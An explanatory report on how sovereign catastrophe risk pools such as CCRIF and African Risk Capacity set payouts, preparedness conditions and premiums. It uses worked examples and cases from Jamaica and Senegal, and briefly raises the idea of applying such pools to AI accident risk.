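# Catastrophe risk pools for governments: preparedness conditions and their possible use for AI risk

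## What is a sovereign catastrophe risk pool, and how does it pay?

A sovereign catastrophe risk pool is an insurer through which several governments share disaster risk and jointly buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Four such pools exist, in the Caribbean and Central America, Africa, the Pacific and Southeast Asia. They sell parametric insurance, which pays when an index, such as rainfall, wind speed or a computer model's estimate of losses, passes an agreed level. Because no one has to assess the actual damage first, a government can receive the money within days or weeks of a storm, drought or earthquake.

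The oldest pool, the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility (CCRIF), grew out of Hurricane Ivan in 2004. The hurricane cost Grenada and the Cayman Islands each close to 200 percent of their annual GDP, according to CCRIF (2025), and caused losses of more than US$6 billion across the region. Caribbean heads of government then asked the World Bank to help them design a scheme that would deliver cash quickly after the next hurricane.

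Governments are short of cash just after a disaster. They have to clear roads, restore water and feed people immediately, while tax revenue falls and foreign aid has yet to arrive, if it arrives at all. Donors left almost half of the United Nations' humanitarian appeals unmet in 2015, according to the World Bank's *Sovereign Climate and Disaster Risk Pooling* (2017). The same study reports that Vanuatu received a payment of almost US$2 million seven days after Cyclone Pam made landfall in March 2015. The payment was eight times the government's own emergency provision, and part of it was used to fly nurses to the worst-hit areas.

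Insurance is an expensive way to pay for small, frequent losses. A premium has to cover the annual expected loss (the average yearly payout that a model predicts for a policy) plus the costs of the insurer's capital, its operations and information about the risk. Governments therefore do better to pay for minor flood damage from their own reserves and insure against rarer, more severe events.

### One policy, from storm to payout

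A government that buys a CCRIF policy makes three choices in advance. The attachment point is the level of modelled loss at which the policy starts to pay, much like the deductible on a car. The exhaustion point is the loss at which the payout stops growing. Between the two, the government transfers a chosen share of the loss, the ceding percentage, to CCRIF. Two lines of arithmetic follow:

- payout = ceding percentage × (modelled loss − attachment point)
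- coverage limit = ceding percentage × (exhaustion point − attachment point)

The first line applies only when the modelled loss lies between the attachment and exhaustion points. Suppose a government sets the attachment point at US$100 million, the exhaustion point at US$500 million and the ceding percentage at 20. Its coverage limit is US$80 million. The government would receive US$40 million for a storm with a modelled loss of US$300 million, nothing for one of US$90 million, and the full US$80 million for one of US$900 million. Governments usually choose the two points as return periods. An attachment point of five years corresponds to a loss that a country is modelled to exceed about once in five years. In April 2025 CCRIF sold at most US$150 million of cover for each peril. By July 2026 the maximum per policy had risen to US$200 million, according to the World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes'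 *Natural Catastrophes Insurance Cover Individual System Summary Updates* (2026).

CCRIF calculates the modelled loss through a chain of estimates, starting with data on the event from outside bodies, such as storm tracks from the US National Hurricane Center. Its model uses the tracks to estimate wind speeds and storm surge, then estimates the loss in dollars from the buildings and infrastructure exposed to them and how fragile each is. For earthquakes the input is ground shaking, and for rainfall policies it is the volume and distribution of rain. CCRIF and the government agree on the model before the policy begins, so that neither can dispute the method after an event.

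Jamaica went through this process in 2025. Hurricane Melissa struck on 28 October as a Category 5 storm with winds of 295 km/h, the strongest hurricane in the country's recorded history, and more than 60 percent of the island lost electricity, according to CCRIF's *Livelihood Protection Policy Jamaica (FAQs)* (2025). Jamaica held CCRIF policies for tropical cyclones, excess rainfall and earthquakes. On 31 October, CCRIF (2025) announced a payout of US$70.8 million on the cyclone policy, the largest single payout in its history. It advanced US$8 million of this on 3 November. On 6 November, CCRIF (2025) announced a further US$21.1 million on the rainfall policy and promised the remaining US$62.8 million on the cyclone policy by 13 November. Rainfall payouts take longer to calculate because rain falls so unevenly.

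The two payouts totalled US$91.9 million. CCRIF later reported that it had made both within 14 days of the event, as it normally promises. 13 November was sixteen days after landfall, so either the last instalment arrived before that date or CCRIF starts its count after landfall. Neither announcement included the modelled loss or the attachment point, so outsiders cannot check the payouts against the formula.

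The US$91.9 million was about 1 percent of the damage, which The Royal Gazette put at US$8.8 billion. CCRIF says it aims only to supply quick cash, not to cover all losses, and Jamaica had planned accordingly. The finance minister, Fayval Williams, explained the plan in a speech reported by the trade publication Artemis in *Jamaica builds on parametric disaster risk financing for 2025* (2025). The government first moves money within its budget, then draws on its own contingency and disaster funds, then on credit lines agreed in advance, and uses insurance for severe and infrequent events. The top layer was a US$150 million catastrophe bond, whose investors lose their money if a storm meets set conditions. An outside firm, AIR Worldwide, found that Melissa's central pressure and path met them, and the World Bank (2025), which had issued the bond, announced a full payout.

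Together, the layers gave Jamaica access to up to US$662 million, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa*. The International Monetary Fund approved another US$415 million in January 2026. CCRIF accounted for about a seventh of the US$662 million, and its cash mattered mainly for its timing.

A year earlier, CCRIF had paid Jamaica US$26.6 million for Hurricane Beryl, while the bond paid nothing, although both contracts were parametric. Critics complained, but Jamaica had bought the bond for the most extreme events, and Beryl did not meet its payout conditions.

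Basis risk is the risk that a parametric payout does not match the loss suffered. A government may get nothing after serious damage, or money after little. Cyclone Vaianu flooded parts of western Fiji and displaced people between 6 and 8 April 2026, but fell just short of the thresholds in Fiji's policy with the Pacific pool, as (Re)in Asia reported in *Fiji gets US$540k support from PCRIC after Cyclone Vaianu falls just short* (2026). The pool's board still approved US$550,000, which Fiji's Ministry of Finance described as exceptional support in *Minister Immanuel acknowledges US$550,000 support* (2026). Finance ministries cannot budget for exceptional payments like this one. CCRIF has tried to address near misses through optional clauses in its contracts. One provides a minimum payment for some events whose modelled loss stays below the attachment point, and others cover losses concentrated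 in a small part of a country.

### Why governments insure together

An insurer must hold enough money to pay claims in a very bad year, and it charges its customers for holding that money. Pooling risks reduces the amount it needs. For example, two countries might each have a 1-in-20 chance every year of a drought that brings a payout of US$10 million, with the droughts independent of each other. An insurer that wants to be able to pay all claims in all but one year in 250 must hold US$10 million for each country if it covers them separately, or US$20 million in total. If it covers both from one fund, US$10 million is enough, because the chance that both countries claim in the same year is 1 in 400, which is below the 1-in-250 limit.

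Diversification does not change the average payout, which in the example is US$1 million a year for the two countries with or without a pool. It reduces the reserve for bad years, and therefore the part of the premium that pays for that reserve.

African Risk Capacity (ARC) consists of an agency of the African Union and an insurance company, ARC Ltd. The company's first pool, in 2014, covered only drought, across five growing seasons in four countries. It sold US$129 million of cover in total, but the pool's losses were modelled to exceed US$62 million only once in 250 years. The World Bank counts this as a 52 percent cut in required capital, assuming that each country insured alone would need its full limit in reserve.

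The benefit of pooling depends on how independent the members' droughts are. In its first season, ARC Ltd had to pay three of its four countries at once. Mauritania, Niger and Senegal had paid US$8 million in premiums between them and were to receive US$25 million in January 2015, Claims Journal (2015) reported. All three lie in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, where one poor rainy season can hurt several harvests. The claims stayed well below US$62 million, but they show why a pool benefits from having members with different weather or covering different perils. The gain from adding members also shrinks as the pool grows. In a World Bank calculation for cyclone risk in a large Asian country with more than 60 provinces, the first twenty provinces to join brought 80 percent of the possible saving on premiums.

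In a bad year, a pool pays the first part of the loss from its joint reserves, and reinsurers, whom it has paid in advance, cover the next part. For its 2015/16 policy year, ARC Ltd kept about US$22.5 million of risk and passed a further US$72.5 million to reinsurers. If the first pool's US$62 million loss had been divided the same way, the reserves would have paid US$22.5 million and the reinsurers US$39.5 million.

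Joint reinsurance and joint reserves both save money. The World Bank estimated that Honduras and Nicaragua would pay 27 percent less in premiums if they bought reinsurance with their neighbours instead of alone, and 41 percent less if they also held joint reserves. The 41 percent figure assumed that donors would provide US$50 million in starting capital. Donors did supply the first reserves of the existing pools. Britain and Germany, for instance, gave ARC Ltd 20-year interest-free loans.

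Reinsurance covers losses only up to a limit, and the pool bears any losses above it. In 2024/25 CCRIF kept US$63 million of risk below and alongside its reinsurance and about US$859 million above it, according to the World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes. Its reserves at the end of May 2026 were US$141.2 million. CCRIF could not pay every member's full limit in the same year, but it does not need to be able to if its models are right about how unlikely such a year is.

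### The four pools

| Pool | Founded | Perils | Members | Total payouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCRIF (Caribbean and Central America) | 2007 | Tropical cyclone, earthquake, excess rainfall, river flood, fisheries losses | 39, of which 23 are governments | About US$500 million |
| ARC (Africa) | 2012; first policies in 2014 | Drought, tropical cyclone, river flood | 39 states (2024) | Over US$170 million by August 2024; US$21.4 million in 2025 |
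| PCRIC (Pacific) | 2016, after a pilot from 2013 | Tropical cyclone, heavy rain, earthquake, tsunami, drought | 8 states (2025) | At least US$6.9 million |
| SEADRIF (Southeast Asia) | 2018 | Flood, typhoon, earthquake, landslide | Owned by the ASEAN+3 states; insures Laos | At least US$7.2 million |

CCRIF reports a total of US$500 million in 83 payouts, which is probably rounded, since the exact sum in July 2026 was US$483.1 million. Its members include electricity and water companies and one tourist attraction. ARC's total to August 2024 comes from African Risk Capacity's *Africa Risk Capacity Integrated Annual Report 2023* (2024), and the amount for 2025 comes from Jain (2026). Neither source covers payouts in the last months of 2024. A country can be a member of ARC without having insurance. In 2016, 32 states had signed its treaty, but only six held policies.

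PCRIC, the Pacific Catastrophe Risk Insurance Company, is far smaller, and so is SEADRIF, the Southeast Asia Disaster Risk Insurance Facility. Their totals in the table are minimums, added up from separate payouts. PCRIC's total consists of US$3.2 million up to the end of 2016, a US$3.5 million payment to Tonga that Scoop reported in *Record Insurance Payout for Tonga Following Cyclone Gita* (2018), and US$250,000 for the Solomon Islands in 2026. PCRIC's cover for 2026–27 is US$68 million, up from US$52 million the season before, according to InsuranceAsia News.

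SEADRIF's total comes from three years of floods and storms in Laos. It paid US$3 million after Typhoon Yagi in 2024 (Araullo, *Gallagher Re places multi-peril reinsurance for SEADRIF and Lao PDR*) and US$2 million in 2025. In September 2026 the Lao government and the World Food Programme, which has its own policy, shared US$2.28 million (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026). SEADRIF has also changed the index, and its current Lao policy pays according to the number of people affected, using official national data (Lao News Agency, *SEADRIF's New Policy Delivers US$2M Payout to Lao PDR in 6 Days*). This number measures harm more directly than wind speed does, which should reduce basis risk.

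The four pools have agreed to explore buying reinsurance together, according to Artemis (*Parametric sovereign risk pools to explore joint reinsurance facility, capital markets access*). Caribbean hurricanes and Sahelian droughts are largely unrelated, so pools can diversify their risks by combining them, just as countries do by joining a pool.

### Moral hazard, preparedness and selective incentives

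Insurance can also create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care because someone else bears part of the loss. A homeowner with full fire cover, for example, might put off replacing bad wiring. Parametric insurance reduces this temptation. A CCRIF payout depends on the storm and on a model agreed beforehand, so a government that lets its bridges decay collects no more than one that maintains them. Some temptation remains, because the promise of cash can make other precautions seem less urgent. An index based on the number of people affected, such as SEADRIF's, needs closer monitoring because that number depends partly on how well the government protected them and on who does the counting.

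Preparedness means arranging in advance how to respond to a disaster, whereas prevention makes the disaster less likely. For example, when CCRIF's fisheries policy begins, the government lists the fishers, boat captains and fish vendors who will receive the money, and it keeps the list up to date. This saves weeks of working out whom to pay after a disaster. ARC has a stricter requirement and insures only governments with an approved contingency plan.

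Such a condition can serve as a selective incentive, the economist Mancur Olson's term in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) for a benefit given only to those who contribute to a common good. Olson argued that large groups often fail to provide common goods, even when every member would gain, because each member hopes to benefit from the others' efforts. A country's preparedness is partly a common good wherever an accident can spread across borders, and insurance that only prepared governments can buy would reward them for providing it. Could such a pool induce states to prepare for accidents caused by AI systems?

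## What must a government do before a pool insures or pays it?

ARC and CCRIF place different conditions on governments. ARC must approve a government's plan for spending a payout before selling it insurance, and it requires a second, more detailed plan before releasing any money. CCRIF's published rules don't require these plans. Its members agree not to spend payouts on certain activities and report afterwards on how they used the money. The evidence supports a contingency plan requirement only for ARC, although people often describe both pools as having one.

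### Qualifying for insurance from ARC

ARC's agency decides whether a government qualifies, and ARC Ltd sells the policy. A government that qualifies receives a Certificate of Good Standing, and ARC Ltd insures no government without one. According to African Risk Capacity's *Criteria for Granting Certificates of Good Standing*, a government had to meet five conditions in 2016:

- It had signed ARC's founding treaty.
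- It had adapted ARC's risk model, Africa RiskView, to local conditions and signed a report accepting the result.
- ARC's Governing Board had approved its Operations Plan, the document in which a government tells ARC how it could use a payout.
- It had paid its membership fees to the agency.
- It had followed its approved plans when spending any earlier payout.

Under the treaty text that African Risk Capacity (2012) published, the agency may not charge a state anything until that state has ratified the treaty, which means formally approving it under national law. Once ten states have ratified, the other signatories have two years to do the same or lose their certificates. A state can leave the treaty with one year's notice. Any policy it already holds continues, but it cannot buy another.

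Adapting the model takes more work. Africa RiskView uses satellite rainfall data to estimate harvests and grazing. It combines these estimates with data on household vulnerability to calculate how many people a drought will affect and what it will cost to help them. An ARC drought policy pays when this estimated cost passes an agreed threshold, so the government's own experts need to check the assumptions behind it. If the model assumes the wrong crop, for example, a country may receive nothing after a failed harvest. Malawi's 2016 dispute with ARC concerned this kind of error. By signing the report, the government accepts that the model adequately describes its risk.

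### How ARC reviews a plan

A technical working group in each country writes the Operations Plan. Its members are usually officials and specialists in disaster management, meteorology, agriculture and food security. ARC trains them, and they can build on any existing national plan. According to African Risk Capacity's *Contingency Planning*, the group first reviews the country's disaster laws, ministries and aid organisations and charts who does what. It then records how the country assesses needs and where past disasters struck. Finally, it works through four scenarios, in which ARC pays nothing, a small amount, a medium amount or a large amount. For each scenario, the group takes the regions and number of people affected from the model, then decides what the government would do, with which partners and by what procedure.

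African Risk Capacity's *Contingency Planning Process* gives the standards for these activities. An activity must be urgent, and the government must be able to make first contact with the recipients within 120 days of the payout. The activity must bring critical help to vulnerable people after a disaster, which rules out general investment. The government should complete it within six months.

ARC based these standards on a cost-benefit analysis of responding early to disasters. According to ARC, the analysis concluded that a payout without a plan is no faster than ordinary aid, and so brings no benefit that would justify the cost of running ARC. It also found larger gains where governments expand an existing programme, such as a social protection scheme, because the staff and lists of recipients are already in place.

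In the early years, the Peer Review Mechanism, a subcommittee of the Governing Board, examined the plans. Under ARC guidance written after 2019, an external Technical Review Committee scores each plan and presents those that meet the minimum standards to the Board. The Board makes the final decision in both cases.

PreventionWeb's statement that other states approve each plan is partly true. Plans go before ARC's Board, and under the treaty the member states elect five of its members from countries that currently hold ARC insurance. The chair of the African Union Commission appoints two more, one with experience of insurance and one with experience of food security and disasters. The elected members have five of the seven votes, or five of eight if the member states appoint an extra member. They serve in a personal capacity, but they have a reason to be lenient, because their own countries'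 plans will come before the same Board. They also have a reason to be strict, because one government's misuse of a payout could drive donors away from the whole pool.

The Board can approve some activities in a plan and refuse others, and the government can still receive its certificate. The government may spend a payout only on the approved activities, but it can resubmit the plan as often as it likes to get the rest approved. It must submit an updated plan every two years, when the Board also rechecks the other conditions.

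Eleven countries had received a certificate by May 2016. Kenya, Mauritania, Mozambique, Niger and Senegal received theirs in March 2014, followed by Burkina Faso, The Gambia, Malawi, Mali and Zimbabwe in May 2015 and Madagascar a year later. A certificate allows a government to buy insurance but does not oblige it to, and Mozambique had one but stayed out of the first pool. Only six states held policies in 2016, so at least five governments that had written an acceptable plan had no cover that year.

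### What Senegal promised

The Republic of Senegal's *Operations Plan of Senegal 2022* (2021) covers 2022 to 2024 and deals only with drought. The government planned to distribute food or cash, distribute livestock feed, and find and treat people with acute malnutrition. An annex contains a budget for cover of up to US$30 million. The plan assigns each task to a named body. For example, the secretariat of the National Council for Food Security coordinates the response, and a separate Food Security Commission buys and delivers the food.

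Much of the plan concerns how to choose the recipients, which happens in stages:

1. A national assessment of food insecurity identifies the worst-hit departments, the districts into which Senegal's regions are divided.
2. Local committees choose the villages and urban neighbourhoods within each department.
3. Assemblies in those villages and neighbourhoods choose households from a national register, under the supervision of a national commission.
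4. Officials carry out a survey to correct mistakes, then pass the final lists to the authorities and to the companies that make mobile payments.

The committee members sign minutes of each meeting, and the assembly keeps a copy. The plan also forbids choosing households on family, ethnic, political or religious grounds. Governments often have to settle such questions in a hurry after a disaster, when everyone involved has something to gain or lose. Senegal settled the method in advance, but the assemblies still have to meet and choose the households once a drought has struck.

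Officials acknowledged that Senegal's food assessments depend on money from outside partners, which does not always arrive on time. They also said that after ARC paid Senegal US$16.5 million for the 2014 drought, the Treasury was slow to pass the money on to the agencies that were to spend it, even though Senegal had an approved plan.

The plan also includes a group of charities, the Start Network, under a scheme called ARC Replica. The network buys a policy identical to the government's and writes its own emergency plan, which the government must approve. It receives its payout in a separate account and works in areas it has agreed with the government. Six of its member organisations, including Oxfam and Save the Children, take part in Senegal. After a drought in 2019, the government and the network together received US$23.1 million.

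### From a failed season to a payment

A government with a Certificate of Good Standing must also submit a Final Implementation Plan to receive the money from a later payout. ARC requires this detailed spending plan once a payout is likely or triggered. The Operations Plan may offer several activities, and the Final Implementation Plan should state which of them the government will carry out, where and for how many people. The government can include an activity that the Board has not approved only if the Board agrees that the change is necessary and a proper use of the money.

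Under ARC's 2016 criteria, a drought payout is "likely" if it is more than 70 percent certain about 60 to 70 days before ARC would pay. It is also likely if, at the end of the sowing period, the country is certain to receive money whatever the weather for the rest of the season. ARC's director general can also declare a payout likely after monitoring the model.

Suppose a policy's payout date is 1 January. Under the 70 percent rule, ARC could declare between 23 October and 2 November that a payout is likely. In 2014, governments had to submit the Final Implementation Plan at least one month before the payout date, so the deadline would be 1 December. Officials would have 29 to 39 days to write it. If ARC paid on time, the government would have until 1 May to make first contact with the recipients.

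Senegal went through this process for ARC's first payouts. Its officials surveyed rural households in October 2014 and used the results to update their figures, estimating that the drought had already affected 477,938 people and could affect 927,416 by March 2015. The Republic of Senegal's *Final Implementation Plan* (2014) proposed giving each recipient 15 kilograms of rice a month in 37 of 45 departments and selling animal feed at a subsidised price. It also included the bank account for the payout, the names and telephone numbers of the officials responsible, and a start date of January 2015 for choosing recipients. According to Claims Journal's *Drought Triggers ARC Insurance Payout In Africa's Sahel Region* (2015), the Board's Peer Review Mechanism certified these plans before ARC paid.

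Floods and cyclones come without such a warning period. ARC asks for the Final Implementation Plan only after the event has triggered the policy, so the government has to write it during the emergency.

### What happens if a government breaks its plan

ARC continues to check on a government after paying it. African Risk Capacity (2021) lists monthly reports, field monitoring, a financial audit and a process audit. The director general passes the findings to the Board, which decides whether the government has complied.

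According to African Risk Capacity, the penalties depend on how serious the breach is, and the most important is loss of the certificate. If the Board finds at a two-yearly review that a government no longer meets the conditions, it first sends a written warning and allows time to fix the problem. If a government has broken the rules on spending a payout, the Board can withdraw the certificate immediately. A government that loses its certificate cannot buy insurance and ceases to be a member of ARC Ltd. To qualify again, it must correct the breach or wait for a period that the Board sets.

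If a government loses its certificate while its policy is still active, any payout goes into an escrow account until the matter is settled.

These penalties mostly come after a government has misspent a payout. Losing the certificate affects its next policy, and escrow affects its next payout. A government that has already decided to stop buying cover has little to fear from either, so the penalties work best on those that value the insurance and expect to need it again. Escrow could also delay help to farmers in a new drought because officials misspent the money from an earlier one.

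### CCRIF's rules

A CCRIF member accepts its obligations in a participation agreement. CCRIF (2025) described the rules on payouts in a presentation in February 2025. Governments may not spend a payout on anything that would degrade the environment or harm people, their livelihoods or their assets. A "Negative List" of sixteen entries makes this more specific. Among other things, governments may not use the money to:

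- clear forests, drain wetlands or realign rivers
- build new roads
- take land or move households against their will
- employ forced or child labour
- build anything for military or paramilitary purposes
- rebuild with asbestos.

One entry refers to the "Borrower/Recipient", a term from loan agreements, so CCRIF probably adapted the list from a development bank's rules. The list's main purpose is to prevent harm. A government can comply with every entry and still spend the money slowly, or on people who do not need it.

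The government must also report how it used the payout within six months of receiving it. On CCRIF's form, the government states what share of the money went to each activity, how many people benefited, who made the decision and what other funds it received for the same disaster. It also states when it spent the money. One of the possible answers is more than six months after the event, so a report may partly describe planned spending. In the presentation, CCRIF mentioned no penalty for a late or missing report, and no plan that a government must submit before it buys cover or receives a payout.

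The fisheries policies are an exception because their lists of recipients are drawn up in advance. Grenada and Saint Lucia bought the first ones in 2019, with initial funding from the US State Department. According to Intelligent Insurer's *CCRIF SPC and World Bank issue ‘pioneering’ parametric fisheries insurance* (2019), each policy has two parts. One covers income that fishing communities lose in bad weather, defined as high waves and heavy rain. The other covers cyclone damage to boats, equipment and harbours. CCRIF pays the finance ministry, which quickly passes the money to the people on the list.

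This condition is stricter than ARC's in one respect, because Grenada's list already contains the recipients, while Senegal's Operations Plan explains how to find them. A list is practical for fishing because, before any storm, the government can identify the people who depend on it. Making one for a drought would be much harder, because no one knows beforehand which villages will lose their harvest.

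These policies may be one reason people believe CCRIF requires contingency plans. CCRIF's reporting rule may be another, since a form for reporting how a government used its payout is easy to confuse with a plan for using it.

The Pacific pool, PCRIC, appears to be closer to CCRIF than to ARC. *The Future of Disaster Risk Pooling for Developing Countries* (Martinez-Diaz, Sidner and McClamrock, 2019) found that governments in PCRIC and CCRIF saw flexibility in using payouts as a key advantage. Many preferred to keep this discretion rather than commit in advance to spending that directly helps the poor. ARC, by contrast, has an explicit mandate to support poor and vulnerable people. It is unclear whether SEADRIF, the Southeast Asian pool, asks Laos for a plan before insuring or paying it.

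### Speed, accountability and discretion

ARC's first plan need not delay a payout, because the government writes it before buying the policy, but the second plan can. In a drought, officials can write the second plan while the drought is still developing, and the money can arrive on the planned date. After a cyclone, writing and reviewing the plan delays the money. Jamaica received its first US$8 million from CCRIF six days after Hurricane Melissa made landfall. The government would have had difficulty writing a detailed spending plan and getting a board to approve it in those six days.

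However, a government can receive money quickly and still spend it slowly. CCRIF promises to pay within 14 days but sets no deadline for the money to reach anyone. ARC allows up to 120 days from the payout to the first contact with recipients, which is a long time for a family that has run out of food. That limit doesn't count any delay before the payout. A fairer test of both pools would measure the time from the disaster to the day people receive help.

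ARC has stronger accountability rules than CCRIF. An auditor can compare what a government did with what it promised, and ARC's Board can act on the result. CCRIF relies on an account that the government writes after the event, and has no earlier promise to compare it with. Martinez-Diaz and colleagues found in 2019 that poor tracking made it difficult to tell how much payouts from CCRIF and PCRIC had helped poor and vulnerable people. CCRIF's 2025 form includes a question about whether the money reached women, children and vulnerable groups, which should help if governments answer it fully.

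African Risk Capacity's (ARC's) plans are less useful to outsiders than they could be. Its *Country Operational Plans* page offers documents from only three countries, Côte d'Ivoire, Niger and Senegal, and the most recent expired in 2024. A plan is also evidence only of what a government intended. Senegal's officials wrote in 2021 that the 2014 payout was meant to help 927,416 people. They had forecast the same number in November 2014, before the money arrived, so it cannot show how many people actually received rice.

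Neither approach can guarantee that a payout adds to what a government would have spent anyway. Suppose a government was going to spend US$10 million of its own money on food aid, and ARC then pays it US$10 million for the same purpose. The government can spend the payout as it promised and move its own US$10 million to something else. Auditors would find nothing wrong with how the payout was spent, even though hungry people received no more than they would have without insurance.

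ARC's rules limit governments' freedom, which is a practical problem as well as a political one, because officials who write a plan in 2021 cannot know what a drought in 2024 will look like. ARC lets governments propose several activities and ask for changes later, but the Board has to agree. A CCRIF member can see the damage before deciding whether to put roads, hospitals or cash for farmers first. No one outside the country has to approve that decision, even if it is made badly or for political reasons. ARC's planning and review make most sense where a government's main difficulty is organising relief.

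### Plans for response, not for prevention

ARC requires governments to prepare for droughts, but not to prevent the damage that droughts cause. None of its five conditions requires a government to irrigate fields, promote hardier crops or store more grain. Senegal's plan likewise aims to feed households, save livestock, monitor nutrition and treat the malnourished after the rains have failed. It mentions preventive work, such as an early warning system and a national project on climate resilience, but as background to the insurance.

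ARC's standards exclude general investment and require quick results, which discourages governments from using payouts for prevention. But the form that Senegal completed in 2014 listed boreholes as a possible activity, and a borehole can still supply water in the next drought.

CCRIF lets governments spend payouts on much more. Its reporting form has categories for long-term improvements to roads and water systems, repairs to watersheds and coral reefs, and projects that reduce damage from future disasters, such as installing rain gauges. A Caribbean government can therefore spend a payout on protection against the next hurricane, but CCRIF does not require it to.

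## Does a better-prepared government pay a lower premium?

A better-prepared government usually pays the same premium as any other government with the same risk and cover. Catastrophe pools use risk-based pricing, setting each member's premium by the risk it brings to the pool, without subsidy from other members. A contingency plan helps a government spend a payout well, but it doesn't make a drought or a payout less likely. Preventing damage can lower the premium, mainly because it reduces expected payouts.

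### How a pool calculates a premium

The formula for a premium is:

- premium = annual expected loss + cost of capital + operating cost

Operating cost here includes the cost of information about the risk.

All the numbers in this example are invented. The policy is the one from the earlier payout example, which covers 20 percent of modelled losses between US$100 million and US$500 million and so pays at most US$80 million. The pool's model contains only three possible storms, and at most one can strike in a year.

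| Modelled loss (US$ million) | Chance in a year | Payout (US$ million) | Chance × payout (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6% | 20 | 1.2 |
| 300 | 3% | 40 | 1.2 |
| 600 | 1% | 80 | 0.8 |
| Annual expected loss | | | 3.2 |

The government can expect an average of US$3.2 million a year, although it will receive nothing in nine years out of ten.

The pool also needs capital to pay claims in a bad year. Suppose it holds US$26 million for this policy, which is less than the US$80 million limit because the other members are unlikely to claim at the same time. If capital costs 5 percent a year, this adds US$1.3 million to the premium.

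The World Bank estimated in 2017 that sovereign pools in full operation spend about 10 percent of their premium income on operating costs, compared with 30 percent for traditional insurers. The gap is partly because donors pay for some work, such as developing new products. If operating costs are 10 percent of the premium here, the other two parts, which total US$4.5 million, are the remaining 90 percent, so the premium is US$5 million.

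The government pays a premium of US$5 million a year and receives an average of US$3.2 million a year in payouts. The US$1.8 million difference is the price of having cash quickly after a severe storm. A pool can reduce this difference by diversifying its risks or lowering its running costs. If it discounts the premium by more than US$1.8 million, it will, on average, lose money on the policy.

### Hazard, assets, vulnerability and cover

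A real model contains thousands of simulated storms or earthquakes. In a technical paper revised in 2015, CCRIF described how it calculated the modelled loss and the premium from four kinds of input.

| Input | What it consists of | Can the government change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | How often storms or earthquakes occur, where and how strongly | No |
| Exposed assets | The value of buildings and infrastructure in each square kilometre | Slowly, by building in safer places |
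| Vulnerability | How much damage a given wind speed, storm surge or tremor does to each type of asset | Slowly, by building more strongly |
| Chosen cover | Attachment point, exhaustion point and ceding percentage | Yes, at each renewal |

CCRIF measures vulnerability as the cost of repairing a building divided by the cost of replacing it. If a school would cost US$1 million to replace and a certain wind speed would do US$200,000 of damage, the ratio is 0.2. A stronger roof might reduce it to 0.1, which would halve the modelled loss for that school.

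The model might not account for the new roof, however. In 2015 CCRIF lacked data on individual sites, so it estimated asset values from economic statistics, satellite data and population distribution. It then applied a standard damage curve to each type of asset. If a finance ministry had strengthened one hospital, its premium probably would not have changed. CCRIF overhauled its cyclone and earthquake models for the 2019/20 season and now owns them outright, which makes them easier to update, according to Martinez-Diaz and colleagues. But CCRIF's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) still describes parametric cover as "detached from a specific underlying physical asset".

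The choice of cover has a much more immediate effect on price. In 2024/25, Caribbean governments paid US$33.7 million for US$935 million of cyclone and earthquake cover, and US$19 million for US$148.5 million of rainfall cover, according to the World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes. That is 3.6 cents per dollar of cover for cyclones and earthquakes and 12.8 cents for rainfall. Rainfall cover costs more, largely because it pays out more often. In 2014/15, for example, members chose rainfall policies that started to pay at losses expected once in 5 years. Their cyclone policies started at losses expected once in 10 to 30 years, and their earthquake policies at losses expected once in 20 to 100 years.

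Premiums can also rise for reasons outside a government's control. The cost of insuring Barbados's public infrastructure rose tenfold after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, according to Vivid Economics' *Understanding the role of publicly funded premium subsidies in disaster risk insurance* (2016). Andrew did its worst damage in Florida, but it made reinsurance scarcer and more expensive everywhere. Grenada's CCRIF premium rose from about US$1.8 million to more than US$2 million in 2026. A senior finance official, Mike Sylvester, attributed the increase to recent storms and claims, according to NCB Capital Markets' *Grenada Invests Millions in Disaster Protection*, an investment firm's summary of local news. Buying more cover would also have raised the premium, so the increase alone does not show that claims caused it.

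### Why an approved plan does not make ARC's cover cheaper

An approved Operations Plan gives a government access to ARC's insurance, but the price still depends on its drought risk and the cover it chooses.

Suppose two governments have identical drought risks and identical ARC policies, but one has an excellent plan and the other has a plan that barely passed. The rains fail equally in both countries, the model produces the same estimate for each, and each government receives US$10 million. The first government reaches hungry families in 40 days and the second in 120. The better plan helps those families a great deal, but ARC Ltd has paid both governments the same amount, so it has no saving to pass on as a lower premium.

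If ARC Ltd gave the first government a 10 percent discount anyway, the missing income would have to come from donors, the pool's reserves or the other members. Without such a discount, a government whose plan only just passes pays the same as one with an excellent plan, so the premium gives neither a reason to do more than the minimum.

Planning could affect ARC's price in one indirect way. If a government found a cheaper way to deliver food and ARC lowered the cost of aid in its model, the premium would fall, but so would the payout in every drought that triggered the policy.

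### What a government gains by reducing its losses

The World Bank argues that risk pools encourage governments to invest in reducing risk, because a premium puts a price on that risk. To see how strong this incentive might be, suppose the government in the invented example strengthens its buildings and every modelled loss falls by 20 percent. The three storms would then cause losses of US$160 million, US$240 million and US$480 million, and the payouts would be US$12 million, US$28 million and US$76 million.

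| Annual average (US$ million) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Storm losses | 27.00 | 21.60 |
| Expected payout | 3.20 | 2.32 |
| Premium | 5.00 | 4.02 |
| Premium minus expected payout | 1.80 | 1.70 |

The premium falls by almost US$1 million, but the government can also expect US$0.88 million less in payouts, so it gains only about US$0.1 million a year from the insurance. This assumes that the pool still needs US$26 million of capital for the policy. If the capital fell in proportion to the expected payout, the gain would be about US$0.5 million. Either amount is small compared with the US$5.4 million a year in storm damage that the government and its citizens would avoid with or without insurance.

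The lower premium may also disappear when the government renews its policy. CCRIF's members usually set their policies by return period. If all losses fall by 20 percent, the same return periods correspond to US$80 million and US$400 million instead of US$100 million and US$500 million. To keep its payout limit at US$80 million, the government would have to raise its ceding percentage from 20 to 25. The payouts for the three storms would then be US$20 million, US$40 million and US$80 million, as before, and the premium would return to US$5 million. The government would still be better protected, because the same payouts would cover a larger share of its reduced losses.

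Alternatively, a government with lower risk can buy less insurance. Vivid Economics gives the example of a country that manages drought well, which might choose a policy that pays after 50 days without rain instead of 20. The policy costs less because the longer dry spell is less likely, and the country can cope with the shorter one by itself. This gives governments some reason to manage their risks, but they save by giving up cover they no longer need, and the price of any given policy stays the same.

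CCRIF sets the premium before the policy year begins, and protective work done after that does not change the payout. If a government strengthens its ports halfway through the year, it suffers less damage in the next hurricane and still receives the full payout. It keeps this advantage until CCRIF updates the model, but it also keeps paying a premium based on the old level of risk.

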